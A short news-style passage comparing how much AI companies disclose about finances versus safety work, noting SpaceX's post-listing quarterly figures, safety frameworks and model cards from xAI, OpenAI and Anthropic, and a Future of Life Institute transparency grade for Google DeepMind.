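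So far, going public has led SpaceX to disclose much more about its finances than about its safety work. The company now publishes quarterly figures for AI revenue, capital spending and litigation reserves. xAI already published a safety framework and model cards as part of a private company, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish the same kinds of documents without being listed. Google has been a public company since 2004, yet in July the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a B- for sharing information, the same as OpenAI and lower than Anthropic.
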